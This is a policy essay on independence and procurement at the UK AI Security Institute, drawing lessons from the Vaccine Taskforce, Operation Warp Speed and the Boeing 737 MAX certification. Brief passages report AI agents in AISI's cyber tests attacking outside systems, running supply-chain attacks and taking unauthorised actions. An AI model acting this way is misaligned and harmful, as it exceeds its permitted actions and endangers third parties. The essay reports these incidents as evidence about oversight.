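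These objections are reasonable, but they are not evidence that she favoured any company. An open competition might have taken several weeks, a serious delay in May 2020. Skipping one is much harder to justify when a government has years to plan. In 2022 the High Court ruled that Hancock had breached his equality duties when he filled two other pandemic posts, one of them with Dido Harding.

By December 2020, 38 people at the VTF had registered at least one conflict of interest, and the personnel department and the VTF's programme office shared the register every week. Bingham says that nobody at the VTF was involved with a COVID-19 vaccine company. However, the *Daily Telegraph* reported in September 2020 that Vallance, who chaired the VTF's expert advisory board, held about £600,000 of shares in his former employer, GSK, which was developing one of the seven vaccines. The government said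 that Vallance took no part in commercial decisions.

The VTF at least kept a record that an auditor could check. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* criticised other pandemic buyers for failing to document how they had identified or managed conflicts of interest. A lawyer at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry who was highly critical of the government's work on COVID-19 drugs still credited Bingham and Dix with "the gold standard of independence".

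### Slaoui's shares

Moncef Slaoui, the chief adviser to Operation Warp Speed, had once run GSK's vaccine business and resigned from Moderna's board when he was appointed in May 2020. Both companies were developing vaccines that the programme would support. Slaoui at first kept his Moderna share options, which Senator Elizabeth Warren called "a huge conflict of interest". He then sold the options, worth about $12 million, and promised to give any gain since his appointment to cancer research. But he kept GSK shares worth about $10 million, which he said were for his retirement.

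American law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect companies in which they own shares. The government avoided this restriction by hiring Slaoui as a contractor for $1. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that his contractor status let him escape the ethics rules. Slaoui agreed to donate any increase in the value of his GSK shares to medical research.

That promise removed Slaoui's reward for helping GSK, but he could still lose money if its shares fell. The effect was probably small because GSK was a huge company with many other products. The bigger problem was that, as a contractor, he did not have to disclose his finances as a senior official would, so the public had to take much of this on trust. The FDA provided some reassurance against favouritism towards GSK, since it made its own decisions and never authorised the vaccine that GSK developed with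 Sanofi.

### Hogarth's AI companies

*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists four of his investments that fell directly within his taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold his shares in the first three and gave up any personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company that officials had not considered a conflict. This sale was wise, because Faculty became one of the taskforce's partners within months.

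The agreement fixed the sale price at the shares' value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from any later rise. He gave up a large gain. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in spring 2023 and $183 billion in September 2025. Even allowing for new shares issued in between, a stake in the company would have grown many times over.

Hogarth also agreed to stay out of purchases from companies in which he had an interest, and not to share non-public information. He remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, but withdrew from its decisions about companies within the institute's work. His continued role at Plural is the weakest part of the arrangement, because an investor who knows what the next generation of models can do may think differently about every technology company, and nobody can check how that knowledge affects his advice. Still, Hogarth's safeguards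 were stricter than Slaoui's, and the government published them.

### Staff who come from developers or leave for them

Leung led OpenAI's work on AI governance before joining the government. The AI Security Institute's *About* says that Irving and Chris Summerfield, then its chief scientist and research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Former employees of a developer may still own shares in it, trust its methods too readily, or hold a grudge against it.

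For staff other than Hogarth, only general rules are public. In 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce said that every appointment would follow the department's normal conflicts policy, and that the government's business appointment rules would apply when people left. Under those rules, officials may need to apply for permission to take an outside job, and the government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying former colleagues. The Civil Service Commission took over scrutinising these applications in October 2025.

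Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic shows how hard such conflicts of interest are to judge. He was vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board in 2023 and later became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. At first he planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI.

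The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that a government department had already approved the arrangement. But Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called it "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister. She asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information, and whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by stepping out of decisions.

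Clifford resigned from ARIA three days later. Frances Jones (2026) reports in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* that he agreed to stay until 6 November, with safeguards, while ministers looked for a successor. He had not worked on AISI's tests, and nobody has shown that he misused anything he knew. But a department had approved the arrangement, and public criticism ended it within a week, which suggests that the department's test was too lenient.

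Secondments can make it even harder to distinguish officials from outsiders. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reports that two outside institutes and Faculty had placed staff in the department that housed AISI. In one case, the Tony Blair Institute hired the official who led the government's AI programme, then lent them back to do their old job. The business appointment rules are meant to stop former officials from lobbying old colleagues, but they are of little use if a former official is working alongside them again.

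Research grants create a less obvious conflict. Yoshua Bengio sits on AISI's advisory board, and his non-profit, LawZero, won one of AISI's alignment grants. LawZero may have deserved the grant, and advisers don't necessarily have a say over grants. AISI could remove the doubt by publishing who chose the winners and who recused themselves.

### Buying vaccines and judging models

A conflict of interest at the VTF mostly put public money at risk, because the medicines regulator, a separate organisation with its own staff, judged the vaccines. If Bingham had favoured a company, Britain might have wasted hundreds of millions of pounds on a poor vaccine, but nobody would have received it unless the regulator had made a separate mistake.

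AISI's own staff choose the tasks, decide how much computing a model may use and write up the results. Scores also depend on how much work testers put into a model's instructions and software, so a tester who wanted a lower score could do less of that work. An outsider would struggle to notice this, and usually could not repeat the test on an unreleased model.

The result a biased tester would want is also hard to predict. A developer might welcome a high cyber score because it shows customers and investors how capable the model is, but would probably dislike a report that its safeguards failed in ten minutes. A tester with shares in one company might also be harsher on that company's competitors. So a reviewer could not detect bias just by checking whether AISI was generally lenient towards the industry.

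One reply is that AISI only gives advice. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether it would get binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered for the government by describing AISI's commitment to research on serious emerging risks (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A conflict of interest does less damage in an adviser than in a licensing body, because ministers and developers can ignore bad advice.

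Ministers can ignore bad advice only if they recognise it, and few of them can assess a cyber evaluation. They have other sources, including CAISI and companies such as Irregular, but no British regulator repeats AISI's work before a model goes on sale. If AISI mistakenly reported that a model had weak cyber capabilities, the error might go unnoticed until someone used the model in an attack. AISI's advisory role makes a conflict of interest less serious, but it also leaves nobody with a formal duty to catch the resulting mistake.

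Defenders of AISI can also argue that it has little choice about whom to hire. In 2023, barring anyone with links to developers would have excluded many of the people who understood frontier models. Universities can supply some of these people, as Oxford did, but academics often have industry ties too. An inexperienced tester with no conflicts might easily miss what a model can do, which would be worse than a mild, publicly known conflict.

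This is a good argument for hiring former employees of AI companies, but not for letting them keep shares in the companies they test, because they would be just as skilled after selling the shares. The FDA also needs staff who understand the drug industry, and it generally bars them from owning shares in the companies it regulates. The prospect of a future job is harder to deal with because, unlike shares, it cannot be sold. An engineer on a two-year contract at AISI may reasonably expect the next offer to come from OpenAI or Anthropic.

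### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft but has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. Under the scheme that covered the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing paid and managed them. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people.

The MAX's new flight software, MCAS, could push the nose down if a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful without telling some of the FAA officials who needed to know. Unaware of this, those officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings then triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

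Investigators for the House of Representatives transportation committee reported in 2020 that some Boeing engineers who represented the FAA had known about safety concerns and not passed them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure. The investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions. A government salary was not enough to make those managers independent.

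Still, the FAA had practical reasons to rely on Boeing. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. American airlines also had very few fatal accidents in the previous decade under much the same system. Congress kept the scheme when it reformed certification in December 2020, but required the FAA to approve the individual engineers and banned Boeing's managers from interfering with them.

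An important advantage AISI has over the FAA is that its testers work for the government and examine the model themselves, whereas the FAA often relied on what Boeing's employees told it. A former OpenAI researcher at AISI no longer reports to anyone at OpenAI. AISI would lose much of this advantage if it ran short of staff and borrowed testers from developers, or if it began to accept the companies' own results. It should therefore refuse secondees from any company whose models it tests, even when it is busy.

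AISI has less power than the FAA, which could refuse to certify an aircraft. AISI cannot stop a release and, as Kelly reported in September, developers may withhold their models altogether. Staff who need a company's goodwill may soften a finding even if they own no shares and want no job there.

### Choosing the remedies

Divestment is the best remedy for conflicts that come from owning shares, and AISI should require it of everyone who tests models or approves the results. Hogarth's fixed price is a good rule for leaders, but it would be harsh on an engineer whose savings are mostly in a former employer's shares, particularly if the company is private and allows sales only occasionally. AISI could let that engineer sell at the next opportunity and work on other companies' models until then. In the United States, officials who must sell assets to take a government job can often postpone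 the capital gains tax, and a similar rule would make AISI's requirement easier to accept.

Recusal, or taking no part in a particular decision, is less burdensome but works only for occasional conflicts. Hogarth could recuse himself from decisions about a contract with one company without much effect on the institute. A chief scientist who had to avoid everything involving OpenAI and Anthropic would have little left to do. If several cyber testers came from the same developer, recusal would also keep the people who knew most about its models from testing them.

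Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest that arise from a tester's next job. A long unpaid ban would probably deter applicants, because developers are the main private employers of people with these skills. AISI could instead keep paying departing testers for six months while they do no work on frontier models. If 20 testers a year, each paid £145,000 by AISI, left for developers, this would cost about £1.5 million, or 2% of AISI's annual budget. The delay would give their sensitive knowledge of tests and rivals' models time to go out of date, which happens quickly in this field. It would do less to stop testers from trying to please a future employer while still at AISI.

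AISI could publish, at almost no cost, an annual count of how many testers previously worked for each developer, how many still own shares in it, and where leavers go, without naming junior staff. In August 2026, the Civil Service Commission began releasing monthly figures on how quickly it handles recruitment exceptions and business appointment applications. A count of people who left AISI for companies whose models they had tested would be more useful. Disclosure lets others decide how much weight to give the work, though it does not remove the conflict.

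The best way to protect the results themselves is to have someone else repeat some of them. CAISI or another team with no ties to the developer could rerun a random tenth of AISI's evaluations, choosing its own instructions and software for the model. The computing need not be expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs on Zero Energy cost about $2,000, at $168 for each success. But the developer would have to give the second team access too, and that team would probably also include former industry employees. Even so, two teams with different backgrounds are less likely to make the same convenient mistake.

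Parliament can also examine the institute. MPs can ask who ran a cyber test, where those people used to work and what shares they own, even though they are not qualified to rerun the test. But this depends on getting a meeting. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that AISI had left its July request unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when the committee's members were away.

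## Faster procurement and protected budgets

The VTF's specialists could recommend a vaccine, but each purchase needed a contract, a business case and the agreement of ministers. Britain could have lost its place in the queue if approval was slow. The government shortened some of these steps and kept others. An AI evaluator spends far less than the VTF did and mostly buys different things, so it needs only some of the same freedoms.

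### How Britain bought the Pfizer vaccine

The National Audit Office reported that about 50 of the roughly 190 vaccines in development in April 2020 could start clinical trials that year. Officials cut these to 23 after considering the likely immune response and whether each maker could deliver what it promised, and the VTF examined 12 of them first. It did not score them on a common scale, so an outsider would struggle to check why it preferred one to another. Officials said ministers had to decide on each vaccine as information arrived, and some companies sent their data much later than others.

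The UK government says it agreed outline terms with Pfizer and BioNTech on 20 July. It signed the contract in October. The VTF negotiated every deal separately, trading price against delivery dates, advance payments and rights to cancel. Four of its first five contracts gave Britain some priority over other buyers.

Reading draft contracts carefully mattered as much as speed. *Secrets of the Vaccine Taskforce's success* (Balls, 2021) describes how Vallance and the Prime Minister's aides noticed that an early draft of the AstraZeneca contract did not secure Britain's supply. The government then offered to pay almost all the manufacturing costs in return for guaranteed doses from a British plant. This account comes largely from unnamed ministers and officials, when many people wanted credit for the vaccines.

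Before anyone could sign the Pfizer contract, the business department had to write a full business case, and its accounting officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for the department's spending, had to assess it. The government kept both requirements but sped up the approvals that followed. The department's investment committee took seven to nine days over a VTF proposal instead of the usual four weeks. A single panel of four ministers, one of them from the Treasury, then made the decision, whereas the Treasury and the relevant ministers would normally have considered the proposal separately.

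The government also raised several spending limits. In September 2020 the Treasury let the department approve investments of up to £150 million without asking it each time, up from £70 million. The Cabinet Office raised a separate limit on commercial decisions from £10 million to £50 million. The vaccine contracts, including the Pfizer deal, were too large to benefit and still went to the ministerial panel. The higher limits helped with smaller investments, and by early December a new panel of officials had considered £165 million of these.

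Britain agreed to pay £914 million in advance under its first five vaccine contracts, almost a third of their expected cost of £2.9 billion. Companies used the money to start manufacturing and support their trials. The advance would count towards the price if the regulator approved the vaccine. If it did not, one contract provided for a full refund, two for a partial refund and two for no refund. Auditors did not publish the terms of individual contracts because the government was still negotiating with other companies.

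The companies also wanted an indemnity, a promise that the government would pay legal claims if a vaccine harmed people. Many asked for protection against every possible claim. Ministers agreed to cover only specific circumstances, but four of the five contracts put no limit on what the government might have to pay.

All this cost more than officials had expected. In June 2020 they estimated an average of £294 million per vaccine, but the first five contracts came to about £580 million each. The VTF put the pandemic's economic damage at £20.8 billion a month, so the extra spending per vaccine equalled less than half a day of that damage. Few other government buyers could justify overspending so easily, and an AI evaluator certainly could not.

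### How the VTF's budget worked

The UK Vaccine Taskforce (VTF) had a ring-fenced budget, which a department cannot divert to other purposes. In the VTF's end-of-year report, Sir Richard Sykes called it "inconceivable" that the VTF could have secured its vaccines without this budget and its own route to ministers. Sykes had reviewed the VTF as an outsider but then succeeded Bingham as its chair, so he was not entirely independent.

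The VTF's money came from the Treasury's reserve, so it did not have to compete with the business department's other programmes. The VTF could also move money between its own projects. For example, the department had planned to pay for Oxford's early manufacturing, but the AstraZeneca contract covered much of that cost, so officials spent some of the money elsewhere, including on vaccines.

The Treasury still had considerable control. It did not approve a request for £300 million to manufacture antibody treatments, and it would not fund anything after 2022–23. When the VTF's costs rose, the department had to ask for more money, and the budget increased from £5.2 billion to £6.1 billion in November 2020.

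Official accounts differ on when the Treasury approved the original £5.2 billion. The government's review gives July 2020, while the National Audit Office gives September. If the auditors are right, the VTF agreed terms with Pfizer about two months before it had an approved budget. It could do this because the outline terms were not binding. A department that waits for its full budget before negotiating may lose months unnecessarily.

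### America's flexible contracts

American agencies normally buy goods and services under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long set of rules on matters such as competition and accounting. An other transaction agreement (OTA) is exempt from these rules, so the agency and the company can negotiate terms for one project from scratch. An agency can use OTAs only if Congress has authorized it to do so.

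GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) found that three departments had committed at least $12.5 billion through other transaction agreements (OTAs) by March 2021, including $8.9 billion for vaccines. For six vaccine agreements, the median time from inviting proposals to award was 54 days. GAO had earlier found a median of about nine months for 129 ordinary weapons-system contracts.

The type of contract probably explains only part of the speed of the vaccine awards. The 11 Defense Department OTAs that GAO examined in 2019 took a median of nearly ten months, although the samples were small and the projects very different. Officials also added vaccine work to existing agreements and let some companies start before settling all the terms. They told Congress about the largest awards within a week of making them, instead of giving the usual 30 days' notice. The government bought a further 200 million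 doses from Pfizer under ordinary contracts.

Experienced contracting staff also mattered. The health department had too few, so the Army's contracting office handled most of the large vaccine agreements. When the health department took sole charge in 2022, GAO found that it had not addressed the loss of the Defense Department's specialists. An agency that borrows contracting staff for an emergency may develop little contracting skill of its own.

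GAO's main criticism was that outsiders could not track the spending. The public database showed $7.2 billion going to Advanced Technology International, a firm that manages groups of contractors for the government, although nearly all of it went to five drug companies. Agencies also did not correctly identify $1.6 billion of OTAs as pandemic spending. GAO also worried that a management firm that helps run the award process could influence decisions that officials should make.

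The database can now include the names of the companies that do the work. But GAO still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, both about supervising management firms. An AI evaluator that hired one firm to manage all its specialist suppliers would need to avoid the same problems, especially if that firm also worked for AI developers.

### The law on urgent purchases

In 2020 British rules let a public body award a contract directly, without a competition, if it faced extreme urgency that it could not have foreseen and had not caused. Parliament replaced those rules with the *Procurement Act 2023*, which took effect in February 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes that most of the old grounds for direct award survive. The purchase must now be "strictly necessary for reasons of extreme and unavoidable urgency", and there must be no time for a competition.

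The UK government's *Guidance* on direct awards treats urgency as unavoidable only if the buyer did not cause it and could not have foreseen it. The buyer may purchase only what the emergency requires and should start a separate procurement for anything it needs in the longer term. Before awarding the contract, it must also publish a notice explaining why a direct award is justified.

Ministers have a new power to make regulations allowing direct awards to protect life, health or public order in foreseeable emergencies, such as a second wave of a disease. The government expects to use this power rarely, and ministers would have to justify each new set of regulations to Parliament, so it would be a poor way to run a testing programme.

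A public authority cannot rely on urgency of its own making to avoid a competition, as the High Court emphasised in a case about home care in London. TLT's *Apasen v Tower Hamlets* explains that the council abandoned a competition in November 2024, although its existing contracts would expire the following March. It then claimed extreme urgency and awarded new contracts directly to five companies. It later dropped one of them, Apasen, which sued. In August 2026 the court refused to throw out the claim, and noted that a shortened competition could have taken as little as 20 days. The case has yet to go to trial.

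AISI would have an even weaker argument than the council if it claimed urgency for every model release, because new models are the reason it exists and it knows more are coming. Kimi K3 is a harder case, because Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights within 11 days, too soon for even a shortened competition. AISI might have been able to justify an urgent purchase the first time this happened. After that, it should have suppliers under contract before the next release.

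### When the checks disappear

Britain also relied on direct awards for its emergency purchases of protective equipment, and the authorities wasted about two-thirds of the money. A normal competition would not have worked, because hospitals were running short within days, prices were rising and other countries were bidding for the same goods. But officials still needed some way to separate good offers from bad ones.

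The priority lane did this badly. About one in ten of its suppliers won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred other suppliers. PPE Medpro, one of the lane's suppliers, sold the government 25 million surgical gowns. In October 2025 the High Court ordered it to repay about £122 million because it had not shown that the gowns were properly sterilised. The company was going into administration by then, so the ruling did not guarantee that the government would recover the money.

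The National Audit Office found adequate records for some of the contracts it reviewed, but for others officials had not properly documented important decisions. Without those records, an auditor can't easily tell an honest mistake from favouritism.

The VTF also bought without competition, so that alone does not explain the difference. It dealt with a short list of companies, had specialists check their claims, and needed a business case and the agreement of several ministers for each large contract. It also had weeks to decide, rather than days. Balls reports that the equipment failures helped persuade Vallance to bring in outside experts for vaccines. A permanent evaluator can copy these checks fairly cheaply, and it has less excuse for poor records than the equipment buyers had.

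### AISI's budget and what it buys

AISI's funding started with the £100 million the government committed to the AI taskforce in 2023. That November, Rishi Sunak's government promised to keep the unit's annual funding at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the unit could show that it still needed the money. This was an unusually long commitment, but one government cannot bind the next, and Sunak lost power eight months later. The institute survived the change of government and now has £66 million a year.

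The 2025 Spending Review set departments' day-to-day budgets until spring 2029 and their investment budgets until spring 2030. This makes planning easier for AISI's parent department, but it protects AISI only if someone reserves the institute's share of the department's budget. Otherwise, ministers could cut AISI's funding to pay for something else without breaking any promise to the Treasury.

The American institute that became CAISI started with up to $10 million, which Congress provided in March 2024. That is roughly an eighth of AISI's current annual budget. The comparison understates CAISI's resources a little, because CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and can use that agency's staff and laboratories. But Congress normally decides the agency's funding one year at a time, which makes it risky to promise a specialist three years' work.

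Much of AISI's money goes on people. As an illustration, if its roughly 200 staff cost an average of £120,000 each, including pensions, the total would be £24 million a year, leaving £42 million for everything else. Running the whole institute for a year costs about a ninth of the average cost of the VTF's first five vaccine contracts.

Computing time is one expense of evaluating AI. AISI has priority access to the government's AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 AI chips. AISI can run open-weight models on machines like this, but the strongest closed models usually run on servers belonging to their developers or to cloud companies, so it cannot do all its work on publicly funded computers.

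Running a test can be cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's successes on the Zero Energy range cost only about $2,000, but the range took five months to build. Specialist help with building tests is therefore one of AISI's most important purchases. In 2023 its predecessor hired the security firm Trail of Bits, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific and others because it could not recruit enough experts of its own in time.

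Secure facilities are harder to buy quickly. A computer network for dangerous tests needs controls on internet access, live monitoring and people who know how to respond to an alert. AISI had to improve all of these after its agents attacked outsiders in July 2026. Spending heavily on tests but little on containing them would be a false economy. AISI also awards research grants, which need different checks because the recipients are usually expected to publish their results.

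### Freedoms worth keeping

Higher Treasury limits would do little for AISI, because its annual budget is smaller than the £70 million that the business department could approve for a single investment before the VTF's limits rose. Smaller thresholds, such as the Cabinet Office's old £10 million one for commercial decisions, are more likely to constrain AISI, because a multi-year cloud contract could easily exceed them. The government could give AISI a higher limit for computing and test-building only, and have auditors check a random sample of these purchases each year. If the auditors found serious problems, the government could lower the limit again.

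Pre-agreed supplier lists, known as frameworks, would help more. Suppliers compete once for a place, and the buyer then orders from them as needed. AISI could have several firms ready for each kind of test, with prices, security checks and conflict-of-interest rules already settled. The market for AI testing is young, so the list should reopen regularly. The Act allows this through "open frameworks", which can run for up to eight years and must admit new suppliers during that time.

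AISI will sometimes want the same supplier again, because the people who built one cyber range know what went wrong with it. The UK government's *Using your procurement as an enabler for future direct awards* describes how a buyer that has held a competition can award similar work directly to the winner for the next five years, as long as it announced this intention in the original tender. Orders under a framework do not qualify, so AISI would have to choose in advance between a framework and repeat direct awards. Direct awards suit a series of related ranges, while a framework is better for short jobs of many kinds.

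AISI can also avoid ordinary procurement rules without an emergency. The *Procurement Act 2023* exempts research and development services meant to benefit the public, if the contract includes no goods or building works. Designing a new kind of test would probably qualify, but buying servers would not. A department can also exempt a contract if it decides that national security requires it. Parliament excluded ARIA, the research funding agency, from the Act altogether, but AISI does not need that much freedom because the existing exemptions already cover much of its most unusual work.

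These exemptions remove publicity as well as competition. The Act requires public bodies to publish payments of more than £30,000, for example, but only under contracts it covers. Osborne Clarke's *Direct awards get post-pandemic overhaul under the new UK Procurement Act* notes that direct award notices must now confirm that the buyer has prepared a conflicts assessment. AISI should meet the same standard for its exempt contracts. It could publish the supplier, the price and the reason for the choice, and give any secret details to the National Audit Office.

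Multi-year funding is probably the most valuable freedom. It lets AISI offer longer jobs, reserve computing before prices rise and start building a range that it will not use until the following year. But a protected team can continue with a poor project because nobody else can claim the money. A ring-fence for AISI should therefore protect the total and let managers move money within it, as the VTF's did. An outside review halfway through could check whether managers are stopping failed work. Auditors should be able to see how much each abandoned test cost, but should not treat every one as waste.

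AISI needs stricter rules when a supplier is also a developer under test. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell cloud computing. Google also makes its own frontier models, and Microsoft and Amazon have large investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI would have few good alternatives if it avoided all three companies, but it can use more than one of them and keep its most sensitive test designs on government computers. It should also pay normal prices, because free computing or a special discount would save little money and give the developer something to withdraw after an unwelcome report.

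The rest of government may be a more important customer for AI developers than the evaluator is. In June 2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI an OTA worth up to $200 million to develop prototype AI tools, 20 times what Congress had provided for the American testing institute the year before. A department that relies on a developer's products may not want to hear that they are unsafe, and it has far more influence over ministers than a small team of testers does. Officials who negotiate such deals should have no say in AISI's budget or in what it publishes. AISI should also report every year how much the whole government pays each developer it tests, including payments through cloud companies.

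## Political authority and access to models

The VTF had the Prime Minister's support and dealt with drug companies as a customer. AISI also has a direct line to the Prime Minister, but it has much less to offer developers. It asks them to share unreleased models but cannot compel them to. In 2026 the American government twice interrupted AISI's access to these models, and British political backing could not prevent it.

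### What the Prime Minister's backing gave the VTF

Bingham's direct line to Boris Johnson would have helped even if she rarely used it, because officials have a reason to settle disagreements quickly when they know a colleague can go to the Prime Minister. The panel of four ministers also saved time, because a department with doubts had to raise them in front of the others instead of leaving the proposal in a queue.

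The VTF also depended on people who did not work for it. The health service had to plan the injections and help find trial volunteers, and the Ministry of Defence had to release Nick Elliott. Bingham could not order any of them to help, but they knew Johnson wanted the vaccines.

Suppliers also had reason to care about a negotiator's political authority. When Pfizer and BioNTech agreed outline terms, the VTF may not yet have had an approved budget, which would have left the companies to guess whether the government would sign. They would probably have believed a negotiator chosen by the Prime Minister more readily than a middle-ranking official, although this is an inference from the timing.

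Johnson's support was not enough to win every argument with the Treasury. Eddie Gray's trouble over antivirals suggests that such backing helps most while ministers badly want the result.

### Why vaccine companies wanted to deal with Britain

British ministers could get what they wanted from vaccine makers by bargaining, because they could offer an early order, advance money, protection against some legal claims and perhaps help with a trial or a factory. Operation Warp Speed also had some power to compel, because the Defense Production Act of 1950 let American officials make suppliers of scarce materials fill the vaccine makers' orders first.

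Britain was a generous customer, but it could not control foreign governments. In January 2021 the European Commission began to require permission for vaccine exports, when Britain was getting Pfizer doses from a factory in Belgium. In March India held up about five million doses of the Oxford vaccine, and the NHS had to slow first injections in April. Britain coped fairly well because it had several suppliers and made much of its Oxford vaccine at home.

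AISI lacks that protection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest public models, are all American companies, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. AISI does not buy their models in bulk or pay to develop them. It can offer the companies free testing by people with access to secret intelligence about attackers, and perhaps some credibility with the public.

### From promises to voluntary agreements

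OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised access to their models in June 2023. Ian Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that September why the state needed it (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He thought the companies had made an earnest effort to test their own models, but that the state could not go on relying on them "marking their own homework".

Political authority worked well inside the British state but less well on the companies. Within 11 weeks, Hogarth had an advisory board that included a deputy national security adviser and the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet let AISI do so.

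Access improved later in 2024. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August, and by the end of the year it had tested models from both companies jointly with AISI. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, and the AI Security Institute has since added a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI state a shared intention to cooperate but are not legally binding, and a developer that stopped sharing models would break no law.

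The government had planned to change this. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and that November Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said he would turn the voluntary testing agreements into law. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that one of his ministers, Feryal Clark, still spoke of legislation in March 2025. It also records that when an MP asked in July whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI "at the point of use". For example, the medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices.

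Kanishka Narayan, who later became the AI minister, took a similar position in the Commons. Westminster Brief quotes him listing three things the government was doing to make AI development responsible: building expertise through AISI, developing a private market for checking AI systems, and regulating at the point of use. None of these would require a developer to share an unreleased model.

### The interruptions of 2026

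The American government affected British access in June and again in September. In between, Anthropic released a model without giving it to AISI.

| Dates in 2026 | Models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June to about 1 July | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | The US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone |
| Early September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic released it only to American organisations |
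| 24 September to 11 October | New models from OpenAI and Anthropic | The White House asked both companies to withhold them from AISI until American agencies had tested them |

The last pair of dates are those of newspaper reports, so the request itself may have been older.

The June order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department. Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) explains that the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all customers. Anthropic complained that the government had given no specific details of the security concern, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026).

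Officials restored access for some trusted American firms after two weeks, and lifted the remaining controls once Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. It is unclear whether AISI kept any separate access in the meantime. AISI had Mythos 5 by 25 July, when the agents in its cyber test began attacking outsiders.

OpenAI got milder treatment that summer. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess the model, and released it to the public on 9 July. A week later, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the two companies' restricted cyber models. The White House called this voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

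Paul Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Mythos 5.1 was the first model Anthropic released without submitting it to AISI. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to widen access as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The same week, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

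Politico revealed the White House request on 24 September, two days after Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces it to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber policy. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

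AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra is hard to reconcile with that last claim, unless American testers had already finished with the model. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, but a British official confirmed the request. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Kelly suggests that AISI would not get to test three models the companies had launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company had confirmed this.

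On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had changed its mind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes and that AISI would again see unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately confirm the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). But AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra a month later, before its release, so access to at least one company's models had resumed.

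The American argument had some merit. If a new model can find weaknesses in networks, it makes sense to let American defenders repair their own networks before many people abroad can use the model. But a small team at an allied government's institute poses a much smaller risk than thousands of foreign customers, and its findings could also help American defenders.

Even a seventeen-day interruption can cause pre-deployment testers to miss a model altogether, since developers may release several within a month. This one ended because an American administration chose to end it, and the next interruption might last longer.

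### Whether dependence softens the findings

AISI's published work gives little sign that its need for developers' goodwill leads it to go easy on them. In its August report on unauthorised actions, AISI named the models responsible, even though the incident embarrassed AISI as much as the developers. The Jerusalem Post covered the report under the headline *UK AI Security Institute catches OpenAI, Anthropic breaches in model tests*.

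A better test came on 29 September, when Constantin (2026) reported AISI's unflattering results for OpenAI's model in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. The White House request was still in force, so AISI had a good opportunity to withhold the results if it had wanted to please OpenAI.

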